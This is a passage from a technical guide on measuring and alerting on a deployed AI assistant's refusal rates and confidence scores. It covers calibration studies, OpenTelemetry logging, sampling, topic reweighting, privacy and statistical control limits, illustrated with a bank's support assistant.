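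Agreement among a model's repeated answers to a question is a weak guide to correctness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. For each question, a participant drew 50 answers and noted whether the most common one was correct. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

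The largest model, GPT-4.1, did worst on the science questions. At least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. It was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate, and its expected calibration error was 0.41. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step lowered its calibration error from 0.30 to 0.22.

The participants hadn't recorded which exact versions of the models they used, so Ding repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions on 48 of the science questions. Both models got 48% right, and GPT-4.1 was again the more consistent, but the differences in calibration were too small to be conclusive on so few questions. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and these questions were very hard for it, so its accuracy here doesn't predict how often a current model would be right about bank cards. A current model could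 still fail for the same reason, though, because its answers will be consistent if it repeats the same mistake.

### Confidence the model states

Having the model add a line such as "Confidence: 85%" to its answer costs much less, since it takes only a few extra tokens. It works with any model that follows instructions, and the operator's software only has to remove the line before the user sees it. But the number is also generated text, and it may have little connection with whether the answer is right.

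In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested whether stated confidence falls when a model makes a mistake. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters made 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems. After each step, they gave one confidence percentage for that step and another for the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then identified the first wrong step in 2,017 of the attempts, using a reference solution and without seeing the stated percentages. Theron checked 30 attempts by hand and chose the same step as Claude in 28.

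At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Llama 3.1 8B's confidence fell by at least ten percentage points at 8.7% of its first errors, compared with 4.1% of matching correct steps. The other three models had drops that large at no more than 1.6% of errors. After adjusting for how far into the solution each step came, the AUROC for telling wrong steps from correct ones was between 0.500 and 0.561.

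With numbers like these, a low-confidence curve would be almost useless. If nearly every answer comes with a stated confidence of 95% or more, a cut-off of 90% will flag almost nothing, before or after a fault.

The models responded to doubt when it came from outside. When Theron replaced the stated confidence at a wrong step with 10%, the models corrected their mistake 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when the figure was 95%. The same change at a correct step made them abandon sound reasoning and cut the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. The models rarely expressed such doubt themselves, although larger models may do better. These results cover only percentages given in the middle of a calculation.

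Ding also compared how well stated confidence and agreement tracked correctness on 50 of the science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.31 for agreement, but with so few questions the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The software could read a stated confidence for only 39 of the 50 questions.

### A second model or the model's internal activity

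A second model can assess an answer. It might be a general-purpose language model that grades the answer, or a smaller one that checks whether the documents the assistant retrieved support it. Either needs only text, so it works with any commercial assistant, but it requires an extra model call per answer.

A system with access to the model's internals can instead use its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Huang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, which answered questions from Capital One's support staff using about 8,500 internal documents. After the model wrote an answer, the system fed the question, the documents and the answer back through it and recorded the activations for each token of the answer. A small network then converted this sequence into a score between 0 and 1. To train the network, the bank's experts reviewed some of the answers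 that staff had marked as helpful or unhelpful.

The score had an AUROC of 0.772. A method based on token probabilities reached 0.663, and a document-checking model from Vectara reached 0.590, or 0.634 after further training on the bank's data. The comparisons used one bank's private data, so other researchers can't repeat them.

The bank used the score to decide which answers to show:

| Cut-off | Answers withheld | Displayed answers that were correct |
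|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 14.4% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 29.9% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 52.0% | 97% |

Out of 1,000 answers, about 900 were correct. The cut-off of 0.5 withheld about 299, of which roughly 65 were wrong and 234 were right. So even the best score in the comparison flagged more than three correct answers for every wrong one. The table also shows that the same answers could give a low-confidence share of 14%, 30% or 52% depending on the cut-off, so an operator can learn little about quality from the level alone.

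The second pass took about 0.2 seconds on average, or 0.13 seconds when the system stopped at the middle layer and used the activations from there. Every new model would need its own training. Companies that rent a model through an interface can't use this method because the interface does not return activations.

| Source of the score | Extra cost per answer | Possible with a rented model? |
|---|---|---|
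| Token probabilities | Almost nothing | Sometimes: some OpenAI models with reasoning off, but not Gemini 3 |
| Agreement | Several more answers, plus comparisons if they are prose | Yes |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens | Yes |
| Second model | One more model call | Yes |
| Activations | A second pass through the model, and training for each model | No |

### Why an average can work when single scores do not

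An operator watching a dashboard needs to know whether more answers are wrong than usual, not which ones, so a score that only weakly predicts errors may be good enough.

Suppose a calibrated score takes only two values, with half of the answers scoring 0.85 and half scoring 0.75, so 80% are correct overall. The AUROC is only 0.58 because wrong answers often have the same score as correct ones, but the average score of 0.80 still matches the share of correct answers. If a fault in document retrieval then moves most answers into the weaker group, so that 90% score 0.75, the average falls to 0.76. The share of correct answers also falls to 76% if the score is still calibrated. Over 10,000 answers, chance would typically move the average score by only about 0.05 percentage points, so a four-point fall would be easy to see.

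Averaging scores over many answers reduces error only when some scores are too high and others too low, because those errors cancel out. If a new model gives every answer a score 0.05 higher without being any more accurate, the average also rises by 0.05, and collecting more answers won't correct it.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested how well averaging works. They ran nine open models from six families, with 3 to 20 billion parameters, on ten sets of mathematics and science questions. They summarized the token entropies of each answer with a few statistics, such as the mean, maximum and spread. A simple statistical model, trained on labelled answers, converted these statistics into a probability that the answer was correct. They then averaged the probabilities to estimate accuracy on a whole set of questions.

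After training on one easy set and one very hard set, the method estimated accuracy on the eight remaining sets. The average error ranged from 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-Mini to 15 for GPT-OSS 20B. The error was almost unrelated to how well the score separated individual right answers from wrong ones. Some estimates were accurate even where that separation was close to chance.

The choice of training questions mattered more than the statistical method. The typical error was between 20 and 27 points, depending on the model, when training used one set of questions, and between 6 and 16 when it used four sets. Training only on hard questions gave the worst results because they provided too few examples of correct answers, and an operator who labels only complaints would have the same problem.

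A simple cut-off did at least as well as the more elaborate method, which is convenient for a dashboard that counts low-confidence answers. In this older approach, called average thresholded confidence, the operator uses labelled answers to choose a cut-off so that the share of answers on the confident side equals the share that are correct. The share of new answers on the confident side is then the estimated accuracy. With the highest entropy in each answer as the score, the typical error across all the training sets was 8 points, compared with 13 for the elaborate method. The two tied at 9 points when the training questions combined the easy and very hard sets.

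Results were more mixed on requests like those in ordinary chatbot traffic. The same nine models responded to real users' prompts in 11 categories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini graded the responses from 1 to 10. The method then predicted the average grade in each category after training on the other ten. For Phi-3.5-Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma models, the correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five models it ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and with only 11 categories, none was clearly different from zero. Response length didn't explain the successes. For Phi-3.5-Mini, length alone gave a correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.91 for entropy.

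Memoli Buffa and Del Corro could not explain why the method worked on some models and not others, and success on the mathematics questions did not predict success on the chat prompts. Ministral 3 3B, from the French company Mistral, had a correlation of 0.98 on the mathematics questions after training on the easy and very hard sets, but −0.22 on the chat prompts. An operator would have to test the method on its own model and traffic before relying on it.

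There is a further difficulty for live monitoring. The study compared different subjects at one time, whereas an operator compares similar traffic before and after a change. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro warn that new instructions, a different answer format or a different randomness setting can shift the entropies without changing the quality of the answers, and they recommend retraining the method whenever the set-up changes. But edits to the set-up are among the faults an operator most wants to catch. If the low-confidence share jumps just after an edit to the system prompt, the jump shows that the model's output has changed, and someone has to read a sample of answers to find out whether they have got worse. (A change in output can be useful evidence in itself, since operators also use log-probabilities to check whether a provider has altered the model.)

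### Hard cases

Suppose the bank shortens the time limit for disputing a payment from 120 days to 60, but the old document stays in its search index. The assistant tells every customer that they have 120 days. The token probabilities are high because the document in the prompt gives that number, and ten repeated answers all agree. The model may well state a confidence of 95%, and a second model that compares the answer with the document finds it fully supported. No score falls below the cut-off, so the low-confidence curve stays flat for as long as the assistant keeps giving the wrong answer.

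The same thing can happen without a bad document if the model has learned something false. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong on 28% of the science questions it answered for every participant who tried the question, even though their prompts were worded differently. Asking a second model from another company won't catch every such error either. In a smaller check, Ding found that Claude and GPT models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, at least among the smaller models. To catch a confidently wrong answer, the operator has to compare it with something known to be true, such as the current terms and conditions.

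Open questions cause the opposite problem. If a customer asks for names for a savings pot, ten answers might suggest ten different names. Semantic entropy would then be 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers, even if every suggestion was good. Entropy can also be high because the question is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues give the example of someone asking for the payment deadline on a type of card that comes in several versions with similar documents. Unlike the savings names, that answer is useful to flag, because the assistant should have asked which card the customer meant. If the operator uses one cut-off for all traffic, a rise in requests for ideas will look like a rise in doubtful answers. The operator can avoid this by plotting factual and open-ended requests separately, or by leaving out the open-ended ones.

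Polite hedging should not count by itself. An answer such as "You have 60 days, but please check your card's terms" may contain a caution only because the system prompt requires one. If the bank adds that requirement, a monitor that counts phrases like "please check" will show a large, sudden jump, although the assistant is no less accurate than before. The average token probability may even rise, since a stock sentence consists mostly of predictable words. An operator can count hedging phrases to track the assistant's style, but the low-confidence curve should depend on the score for the part of the answer that the customer asked for.

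An honest "I don't know" needs a separate rule because it would count as a confident answer under several of the scores. The phrase is short and common, so its tokens can have high probabilities, and if the model gives it ten times out of ten, agreement is perfect. The operator therefore has to recognise these answers by their wording, as with refusals, and give them the lowest score whatever the calculation produces. "I don't know" may be the best reply available to a single customer, but a sudden rise in such replies is worth investigating because the assistant could have stopped receiving the documents it needs.

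## Turning labelled answers into a live rate

An operator can label a single response with a refusal detector and a confidence score. To show how the rate changes over time, the operator's software has to record every response, attach the labels, add up the records by time and slice, store the totals and plot them. The choices made at each step can move the plotted rate by several percentage points even when the assistant's behavior hasn't changed.

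### One record per response

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant how to dispute a payment, and it replies, "Your branch would be the best place to ask." Using OpenTelemetry's field names where they exist, the operator's software could write one record when the reply ends and another when a model judge has read it:

| Record | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Response | `gen_ai.operation.name` | `chat` |
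| Response | `gen_ai.request.model` | `example-model` |
| Response | `gen_ai.response.model` | `example-model-2026-11-02` |
| Response | `gen_ai.response.id` | `resp-123` |
| Response | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `conv-456` |
| Response | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | `["stop"]` |
| Response | `bank.prompt_version` | `41` |
| Response | `bank.attempt` | `1` |
| Judgement | `gen_ai.evaluation.name` | `refusal` |
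| Judgement | `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label` | `refused` |
| Judgement | `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value` | `0.94` |
| Judgement | `gen_ai.response.id` | `resp-123` |

The finish reason is `stop`, so only the judge's label marks the reply as a refusal. The response identifier is in both records so the software can match them.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines the judge's record for any kind of evaluation, such as whether an answer is relevant. Operators choose their own labels, which should be few and documented. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that OpenTelemetry only provides a place for the result, and something else has to do the judging. OpenTelemetry has a field for a prompt's name but none for its version or for refusals, so the operator would have to add the two fields that begin with `bank`.

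The field names may still change. According to Wang, OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. As of August 21, they had the status "Development" and no official release. Tools built on an older version keep writing that version until someone switches on the new one, so two parts of the same product may use different names for the same thing.

Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warns in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that mismatched names produce zeros on a dashboard and no error message. Some tools replace the standard names with their own, and one sends every number as text. A false zero would be easier to miss on a refusal chart than on a traffic chart, because the assistant could plausibly have refused nothing that day. Groves recommends looking at the raw records and checking them with Weaver, OpenTelemetry's tool for comparing records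 with the definitions.

Adding this record-keeping to each new software framework takes engineers substantial time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project is testing whether AI agents can do much of the work while engineers review the results. Groves cautions that language models tend to write the old field names because most existing code uses them.

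An operator with many products can save some of this work by writing the records at a gateway, a program that its model calls pass through. Wang, whose company sells one, notes that a gateway can't record document searches or tools that run inside the application, or any call that bypasses it.

### Adding up the records

The software groups responses into five-minute intervals by the time each response ended, even if its label arrives later. Suppose that by 12:05 the judge has labelled only half of the 10,000 responses since the bank's noon edit, and 200 of those 5,000 are refusals, or 4%. If the software counts the unlabelled half as answered, it plots 200 out of 10,000, or 2%, and the newest point doesn't show the fault. The software should divide by the number of responses labelled and mark the point as provisional.

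The monitoring system should store counts, because averaging percentages from groups of different sizes gives the wrong overall rate. If the assistant refuses 20 of 100 requests in Portuguese and 198 of 9,900 in other languages, the two rates are 20% and 2%, and their average is 11%. Adding the counts gives 218 refusals out of 10,000 requests, or 2.18%.

With ten languages, five products, four model versions and three prompt versions, there are 600 combinations, and the average combination has fewer than 17 responses per interval. Storing separate totals for each language, each product, each model version and each prompt version requires only 22 curves. The operator can keep individual records for a few days in case an engineer needs to examine a particular combination.

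### What belongs on the screen

A usable screen puts the refusal rate next to the facts that an engineer would check first. Ten minutes after the bank's edit, it might look like this:

| Panel | What it shows at 12:10 |
|---|---|
| Refusal rate with baseline band | Two points at 4%, above a band from 1.7% to 2.3% |
| Volume | 10,000 responses per interval, as usual |
| Refusals by source and category | Classifier blocks steady at 50 per interval; model-written refusals up from 150 to 350 |
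| Model version | One version throughout |
| Prompt version | Version 41 ends at 2%; version 42 starts at 4% |
| Release markers | A vertical line at 12:00, labelled "prompt 42" |
| Low-confidence share | Steady |
| Label coverage | Labels attached to every response |

The band covers the range that chance variation would usually produce. The operator's deployment system supplies the release markers, so it has to send a note to the dashboard whenever someone changes the model, the prompt, a filter or the document collection.

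The volume panel is useful because a rate can't reveal missing records. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) describes a system in which every service stays available while one transfer between them silently drops data. If the bank lost half of its records at random this way, the screen would show 100 refusals out of 5,000 responses. The rate would still be 2%, and only the volume would fall. Losing records of one kind is harder to notice. If the software fails to process empty answers and drops all 50 classifier blocks, the rate falls to 150 out of 9,950, or 1.5%, while the volume falls by only half a percent. The panel that separates refusals by source would show the classifier blocks dropping to zero.

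### Responses, sessions or users

Suppose the assistant's 2.88 million responses in a day belong to 720,000 sessions, or conversations, with 360,000 users:

| Counted by | With at least one refusal | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 57,600 | 2,880,000 | 2% |
| Session | 43,200 | 720,000 | 6% |
| User | 28,800 | 360,000 | 8% |

All three rates are correct. A manager who wants to know how many customers the assistant turned away needs the 8% rate, but an engineer who compares it with last month's 2% will think something has broken.

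The rate per response suits fast alerts because each response is complete within seconds. Sessions have no definite end, so the operator has to choose when to count one as over, such as after 30 minutes of silence, and wait that long for the final figure. The rate per session also rises if sessions become longer, because each one has more chances to include a refusal.

The rate per response has a different weakness, which is that a single user can move it. If someone's script sends 300 forbidden requests in five minutes and the assistant correctly declines them all, the refusal rate rises from 2% (200 out of 10,000) to 4.9% (500 out of 10,300), while the number of users with a refusal rises by one. Plotting both rates makes this case easy to recognize.

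User counts take more work to store. A customer who writes at 12:03 and again at 12:07 appears in two five-minute intervals, so adding up the hour's twelve counts would count that customer twice. The software needs an identifier to remove the repeats. OpenTelemetry's generative-AI fields include an identifier for the conversation but not for the user, and even the conversation identifier may be missing if the application manages its own chat history and its developers haven't added one.

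### When the software tries again

Many applications resend a request automatically after a refusal. Suppose the bank releases a version that resends up to three times, and each new attempt has an even chance of getting an answer. For 10,000 customer requests, the counts would be:

| Attempt | Responses | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 200 |
| Second | 200 | 100 |
| Third | 100 | 50 |
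| Fourth | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 10,350 | 375 |

The rate per response rises from 2% to 3.6%, enough to set off the 3% rule, even though the service has become much better for customers. Only 25 requests now end without an answer, compared with 200 before the release. If none of the new attempts had worked, the rate would have been 7.5% (800 refusals out of 10,600 responses), with the same 200 requests unanswered as before.

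If the software records each attempt's number, the operator can plot the share of first attempts that end in a refusal. That share stays at 2%, as it should, because neither the model nor its filter has changed. The share of requests still unanswered after the last attempt falls from 2% to 0.25%.

To number the attempts, the software has to group the calls that belong together. OpenTelemetry gives all the steps of one job a common trace identifier, as Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* explains. Automatic retries that run inside the same job are therefore easy to group. A customer who rewords the question usually starts a new job. The conversation identifier connects the two messages, but the software would have to compare their meanings to tell a second attempt from a new question.

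Duplicate records can also distort the rate. Groves notes that some frameworks now write their own OpenTelemetry records, and that an add-on installed earlier may write a second copy. Suppose one product has 100 refusals in 2,000 responses, and the other products together have 100 in 8,000. If only the first product's records are duplicated, the overall rate rises from 2% (200 of 10,000) to 2.5% (300 of 12,000). Keeping one record per response identifier fixes this.

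### Judging only some of the responses

Every response comes with a stop reason and policy categories, so the operator can count these across all traffic at almost no cost. Running a model judge on every response costs too much, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro note that in practice judges evaluate only a small portion of traffic. For the example assistant, judging a 5% sample takes 144,000 calls a day.

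The cost of sampling is a noisier curve. The standard error, which measures how far a rate typically strays from its true value by chance, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the true rate and *n* is the number of responses judged. At a true rate of 2%, it is 0.14 percentage points for 10,000 responses and 0.63 points for 500. About 95% of points fall within two standard errors, so the full count usually stays between 1.7% and 2.3%, while the 5% sample wanders between about 0.7% and 3.3%. These figures assume that the judge makes no mistakes.

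The operator can recover the precision by combining twenty intervals of 500 judged responses, which contain as much information as one interval of 10,000 but take 100 minutes. A large fault shows up much sooner. In the first 15 minutes after the bank's edit, the judge would read 1,500 responses and find about 60 refusals instead of the usual 30. The long delay matters for smaller changes, such as a rise from 2% to 2.5%.

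Sampling works worst for small slices of traffic. Of the 100 responses in Portuguese in each interval, a 5% sample includes five, and at a 2% refusal rate the judge would find one refusal every 50 minutes on average. For almost the same money, the operator could judge every Portuguese response and 4% of the other 9,900, which takes 496 calls per interval instead of 500. Each judged response in another language then counts as 25 in the total. If the judge finds two refusals in Portuguese and eight in other languages, the estimate is 2 + 8 × 25 = 202 refusals out of 10,000.

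Without such weights, an uneven sample can give a very inaccurate rate. For example, an operator might keep every refusal for engineers to read, but only 5% of other responses to save storage. If the database then held 200 refusals and 490 other responses per interval, the refusal rate calculated from it would be 29%, when the true rate was 2%. The operator can avoid this problem by counting all responses before discarding any.

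Monitoring software can also decide at the start of a call whether to keep a record of it. OpenTelemetry lists five fields that should be available by then, including the provider and the requested model. The finish reason can't be one of them because the model hasn't answered yet, so this kind of sampling is as likely to discard a refusal as any other response.

### When people ask different things

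Suppose 2% of the requests to a general-purpose assistant are biology questions, and it refuses half of those and 1% of everything else. Its overall refusal rate is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.98%. If biology questions double to 4% of requests, perhaps because of an outbreak in the news, the rate becomes 0.04 × 50% + 0.96 × 1% = 2.96%. The rate has risen by about half, although the assistant would respond to any given question as it did before.

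To remove this effect, the operator fixes a standard mix of topics, such as last month's average, and applies the current refusal rates to it:

reweighted rate = sum over topics of (standard share of the topic × current refusal rate for the topic)

With the standard mix of 2% biology and 98% everything else, the rate is again 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 1%, or 1.98%, however many biology questions arrive. Demographers use this method to compare death rates in towns with older and younger populations.

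A real change in the assistant still shows. The last row below has the usual mix of questions, but the assistant has started refusing 2% of ordinary requests instead of 1%:

| Situation | Biology questions refused | Other requests refused | Plain rate | Reweighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 100 of 200 | 98 of 9,800 | 1.98% | 1.98% |
| Twice as many biology questions | 200 of 400 | 96 of 9,600 | 2.96% | 1.98% |
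| Assistant stricter on other requests | 100 of 200 | 196 of 9,800 | 2.96% | 2.96% |

The last two rows have the same plain rate but different reweighted rates. The operator should still plot the plain rate, because 98 more requests than usual go unanswered in both cases.

Reweighting needs a topic label for every request, usually from a small classifier. This classifier should read only the question. If it also reads the reply, it could put some refused biology questions in the other group, because a reply like "I can't help with that" doesn't mention biology.

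The method becomes unstable when a topic with a large standard share receives very few questions. If homework is normally 20% of requests but a school holiday leaves only ten homework questions in an interval, one refusal moves that topic's rate by ten percentage points and the reweighted total by two. Using longer intervals or merging similar topics helps. Reweighting also can't correct for changes within a topic. If the biology questions shift from school revision to growing dangerous bacteria, the assistant will refuse more of them, and both curves will rise even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Finer topics reduce this problem but leave fewer questions in each.

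### Counting without keeping the text

The operator can calculate these rates without permanently storing what customers wrote, because the software can discard the text once each reply is labelled. The operator then keeps only counts by time, model, prompt version, language, topic, stop reason and category. The operator should leave OpenTelemetry's field for the judge's explanation empty, because an explanation might quote the customer.

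An operator that wants to keep the text has two options under OpenTelemetry's conventions, according to Greptime, a database company. The software can attach the text to the response record, where anyone with access to the monitoring system can read it. For sensitive data or heavy traffic, the conventions recommend keeping the text in separate storage, with its own access rules and deletion dates, and putting only a reference to it in the record.

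Turning off text capture doesn't guarantee that records are free of sensitive data. In *Where Sensitive Data Hides in OpenTelemetry Pipelines, and How to Find It*, Kröhling (2026) describes a real bank whose monitoring records contained a password. A program had started with the password in its command line, and an OpenTelemetry tool copied the whole command line into the data attached to every record. The records then went to an outside monitoring company. Kröhling's firm, which sells software for finding such leaks, has also found tax numbers in metrics and access tokens in web addresses.

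Counts can identify people when groups are small. If a business customer has only three users who write in Icelandic, a chart showing one refusal for "biological harm" in that slice reveals a lot about one of three people. Operators commonly hide any figure based on fewer than a chosen number of users, say 20. The limit should apply to users rather than responses, because one person can easily produce 20 responses. Hiding a single figure isn't enough if viewers can work it out from the others. If the screen shows 198 refusals in total, 150 in English and 45 in Portuguese, the remaining language had three. The operator can merge several small languages into one group or show them only over a longer period, but a fault that affects only Icelandic speakers will then take longer to find.

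Some business customers have contracts that forbid the operator to retain their text at all. It can still count their refusals if the contract allows labels, so a spike remains visible. Suppose classifier blocks for a hospital group jump from 10 to 60 an hour. An engineer can see the category, the model version and the minute when the rise began. The engineer can't read the 50 extra requests to find out whether doctors were asking ordinary questions about drug doses, and so can't tell false refusals from correct ones. (Privacy controls also limited what Anthropic's engineers could read when they investigated a fall in answer quality in 2025.)

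Deleting the text also prevents the operator from relabelling old answers. If it discovers in December that its detector has been missing a common form of refusal, it can't run a better detector on November's answers. It therefore has to choose useful labels in advance, such as the topic and the reason given for each refusal. It also can't check the detector's errors on the hospital's traffic, but the engineer can ask the hospital to send some examples, or write similar questions and put them to the live system.

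## When a change in the rate is a spike

The bank's refusal curve moves a little even when nothing is wrong, because each five-minute interval contains different requests. A spike is a rise above the baseline larger than chance variation would plausibly produce. The standard error gives a simple estimate of that variation, but it assumes that the baseline never changes and that refusals are independent of one another. Neither assumption holds for real traffic, so an alert that relies on them can go off many times a day when nothing is wrong.

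### Control limits

A control limit is the value that sets off an alert. It is typically three standard errors from the baseline, which engineers call a three-sigma limit. For 10,000 responses at a true refusal rate of 2%, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, so the upper limit is

2% + 3 × 0.14% = 2.42%

or 242 refusals. If the responses are independent, chance alone takes the rate above this limit in about 0.135% of intervals. The software checks the curve 288 times a day, so the operator should expect 288 × 0.00135 = 0.39 false alarms a day, or about two every five days. A lower limit at 1.58%, to catch a safety filter that has stopped working, would double that number, and every further curve adds false alarms of its own.

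The limit is much higher for a slice with little traffic. With 200 responses in an interval, the standard error is 0.99 points and the limit is about 5%, or ten refusals where the operator expects four. Even this limit is too low, because the figure of 0.135% comes from the normal curve, which fits small counts badly. The exact probability of ten or more refusals is 0.75%, which means about two false alarms a day. Raising the limit to 12 refusals (6%) cuts false alarms to about one every four days. But if a fault then tripled the refusal rate to 6%, the alert would go off in only about half of the intervals.

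The operator has to centre the limit on the rate that the dashboard shows, which depends on the refusal detector. The table applies the three-sigma rule to the detectors that Quan and colleagues tested, for a doubling of the true rate from 2% to 4%:

| Detector | Usual rate shown | Limit | Rate shown after the change | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.00% | 2.42% | 4.00% | 14.3 |
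| GPT-4o | 3.65% | 4.21% | 5.40% | 9.3 |
| Phrase list | 4.85% | 5.49% | 5.90% | 4.9 |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 13.91% | 14.95% | 15.51% | 4.6 |

All four detectors would catch the bank's noon edit in the first full interval. If a smaller fault raised the rate by half a percentage point, the perfect detector would show a change of more than three standard errors, while the phrase list and the SORRY-Bench judge would each show little more than one.

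Heavy traffic causes the opposite problem. Over a whole day of 2.88 million responses, the standard error is only 0.008 points, so a rise from 2% to 2.03% would cross the limit even though it is too small to justify an alert. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a tolerance in the test, which then reports a change only when the data show that performance has fallen by more than an amount chosen in advance. If the bank tolerates a rise of half a point, the alert should go off only when the true rate is clearly above 2.5%. The limit is then 2.5% plus three standard errors, or 2.97%, which is close to the bank's original 3% rule.

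Dolin and colleagues argue in a position paper on medical AI that companies should monitor their products using statistical tests with known error rates. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They collect established tests and list open problems, but report no trial on a live system. They deliberately leave out language models because monitoring is still unsolved even for simpler systems that output a diagnosis or a risk score. An operator can use their formulas, but has to test separately whether they work on an assistant.

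### Daily and weekly cycles

The number of requests changes over the day, and so do their topics. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open models, found that requests were lowest between about 6 and 8 a.m. and highest between 3 and 4 p.m., with a second plateau in the evening. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. On desktop computers, work and careers were the leading topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends, and religion and philosophy rose in the rankings late at night. Neither study measured refusals, but a shift in the mix of topics can change the refusal rate, as the biology questions did.

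Suppose a general-purpose assistant has these two patterns:

| Time | Responses per interval | Usual refusal rate | Three-sigma limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 3 p.m. | 15,000 | 1.6% | 1.91% |
| Sunday, 3 a.m. | 2,500 | 2.6% | 3.55% |

A single limit of 2.42% would trigger false alerts in most intervals early on Sunday, but on Tuesday afternoon it would miss a 50% rise in the refusal rate, to 2.4%.

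The operator can avoid this with a matched baseline, which compares each interval with the same time of the week in the recent past, such as the previous four Tuesdays at 3 p.m. Because the baseline is itself an estimate, its error adds to that of the new interval:

standard error of the difference = √(*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁))

Here *n*₀ is the number of responses behind the baseline and *n*₁ the number in the new interval. With 10,000 responses per interval, the same five minutes on four earlier Tuesdays give 40,000 responses. At a rate of 2%, the standard error rises from 0.14 to 0.157 points and the limit from 2.42% to 2.47%. An operator who kept the limit at 2.42% would get about one false alarm a day instead of 0.39. Averaging over the whole hour gives 480,000 responses and makes the extra error negligible, as long as the rate doesn't change much within the hour. The operator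 also has to leave past incidents out of the baseline and treat a public holiday as the kind of day it resembles.

Confidence scores may need a matched baseline even if the questions stay the same. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They graded all 6,930 answers from 0 to 1 and averaged each batch of ten. The averages showed no overall trend, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of their variance and together moved them by up to 0.139 between peak and trough. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that providers use cheaper methods of running the model when demand is high, but they couldn't observe this. The study measured correctness on one problem with one older model, so it is unknown whether a current assistant's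 confidence scores follow the same cycles. An operator can check by plotting a few weeks of its own scores by hour and weekday.

### When refusals come from the same people

The standard error formula treats 10,000 responses as 10,000 independent observations. Responses to the same person aren't independent, because someone who has just been refused often asks for the same thing again or for something else the assistant will refuse.

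Suppose the 10,000 responses in an interval go to 1,000 users who receive ten each, as could happen if the assistant makes many calls for every task. Suppose also that the correlation between any two responses to the same user is 0.2. This means that if one response is a refusal, the chance that another response to that user is also a refusal is 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 21.6% instead of 2%. The variance of the refusal rate is then larger by a factor of

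1 + (*m* − 1) × *r* = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

where *m* is the number of responses per user and *r* is the correlation. The 10,000 responses are worth only about 3,600 independent ones. The standard error is 0.14 × √2.8 = 0.23 points, so the limit of 2.42% is only 1.8 standard errors above the baseline. Chance takes the rate past it in about 3.6% of intervals, or about ten times a day. A correct three-sigma limit would be 2.70%.

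This effect can be large in real chat logs. To test whether refusals drive users away, Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared conversations in which a model happened to refuse with others in which the same model answered a nearly identical prompt. For one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, a refusal appeared to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to send another message, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request. The 95% confidence interval, allowing for repeated conversations by the same user, runs from −5.9 to 22.2 points, a width of 28. Calculated as if every conversation were independent, the width was at most 12, because Kireyev included only results that precise in the main comparison. Allowing for repeated users therefore made the interval more than twice as wide. That factor doesn't carry over directly to a refusal rate, because the interval is for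 what users did after a refusal, but the dependence comes from the same habit of asking again.

The operator can measure the effect on its own traffic by working out one total per user:

standard error = √(sum over users of (refusals − *p* × responses)²) ÷ *n*

Each bracket contains one user's refusals minus the number expected from that user's responses. When all of a user's refusals arrive together, the bracket is large, and squaring gives it more weight. If the logs have no user identifiers, the operator can group near-identical prompts instead, as Kireyev did for one of the datasets. Grouping by prompt also covers cases where many people paste in the same prompt from a website.

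A cruder method is to calculate how much the rate has varied between comparable intervals in healthy weeks. If ordinary Tuesday afternoons have a standard deviation of 0.25 points where the formula predicts 0.14, the operator should use 0.25. This captures every source of extra variation, including unknown ones, but it needs several weeks of history and doesn't show the cause.

### Shewhart, EWMA and CUSUM charts

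The rules so far judge each interval alone. Factories have used this method since the 1920s under the name of the Shewhart chart, after the engineer Walter Shewhart. In the notation that Dolin and colleagues use, it raises an alert when

*x*ₜ > μ₀ + *L*σ₀

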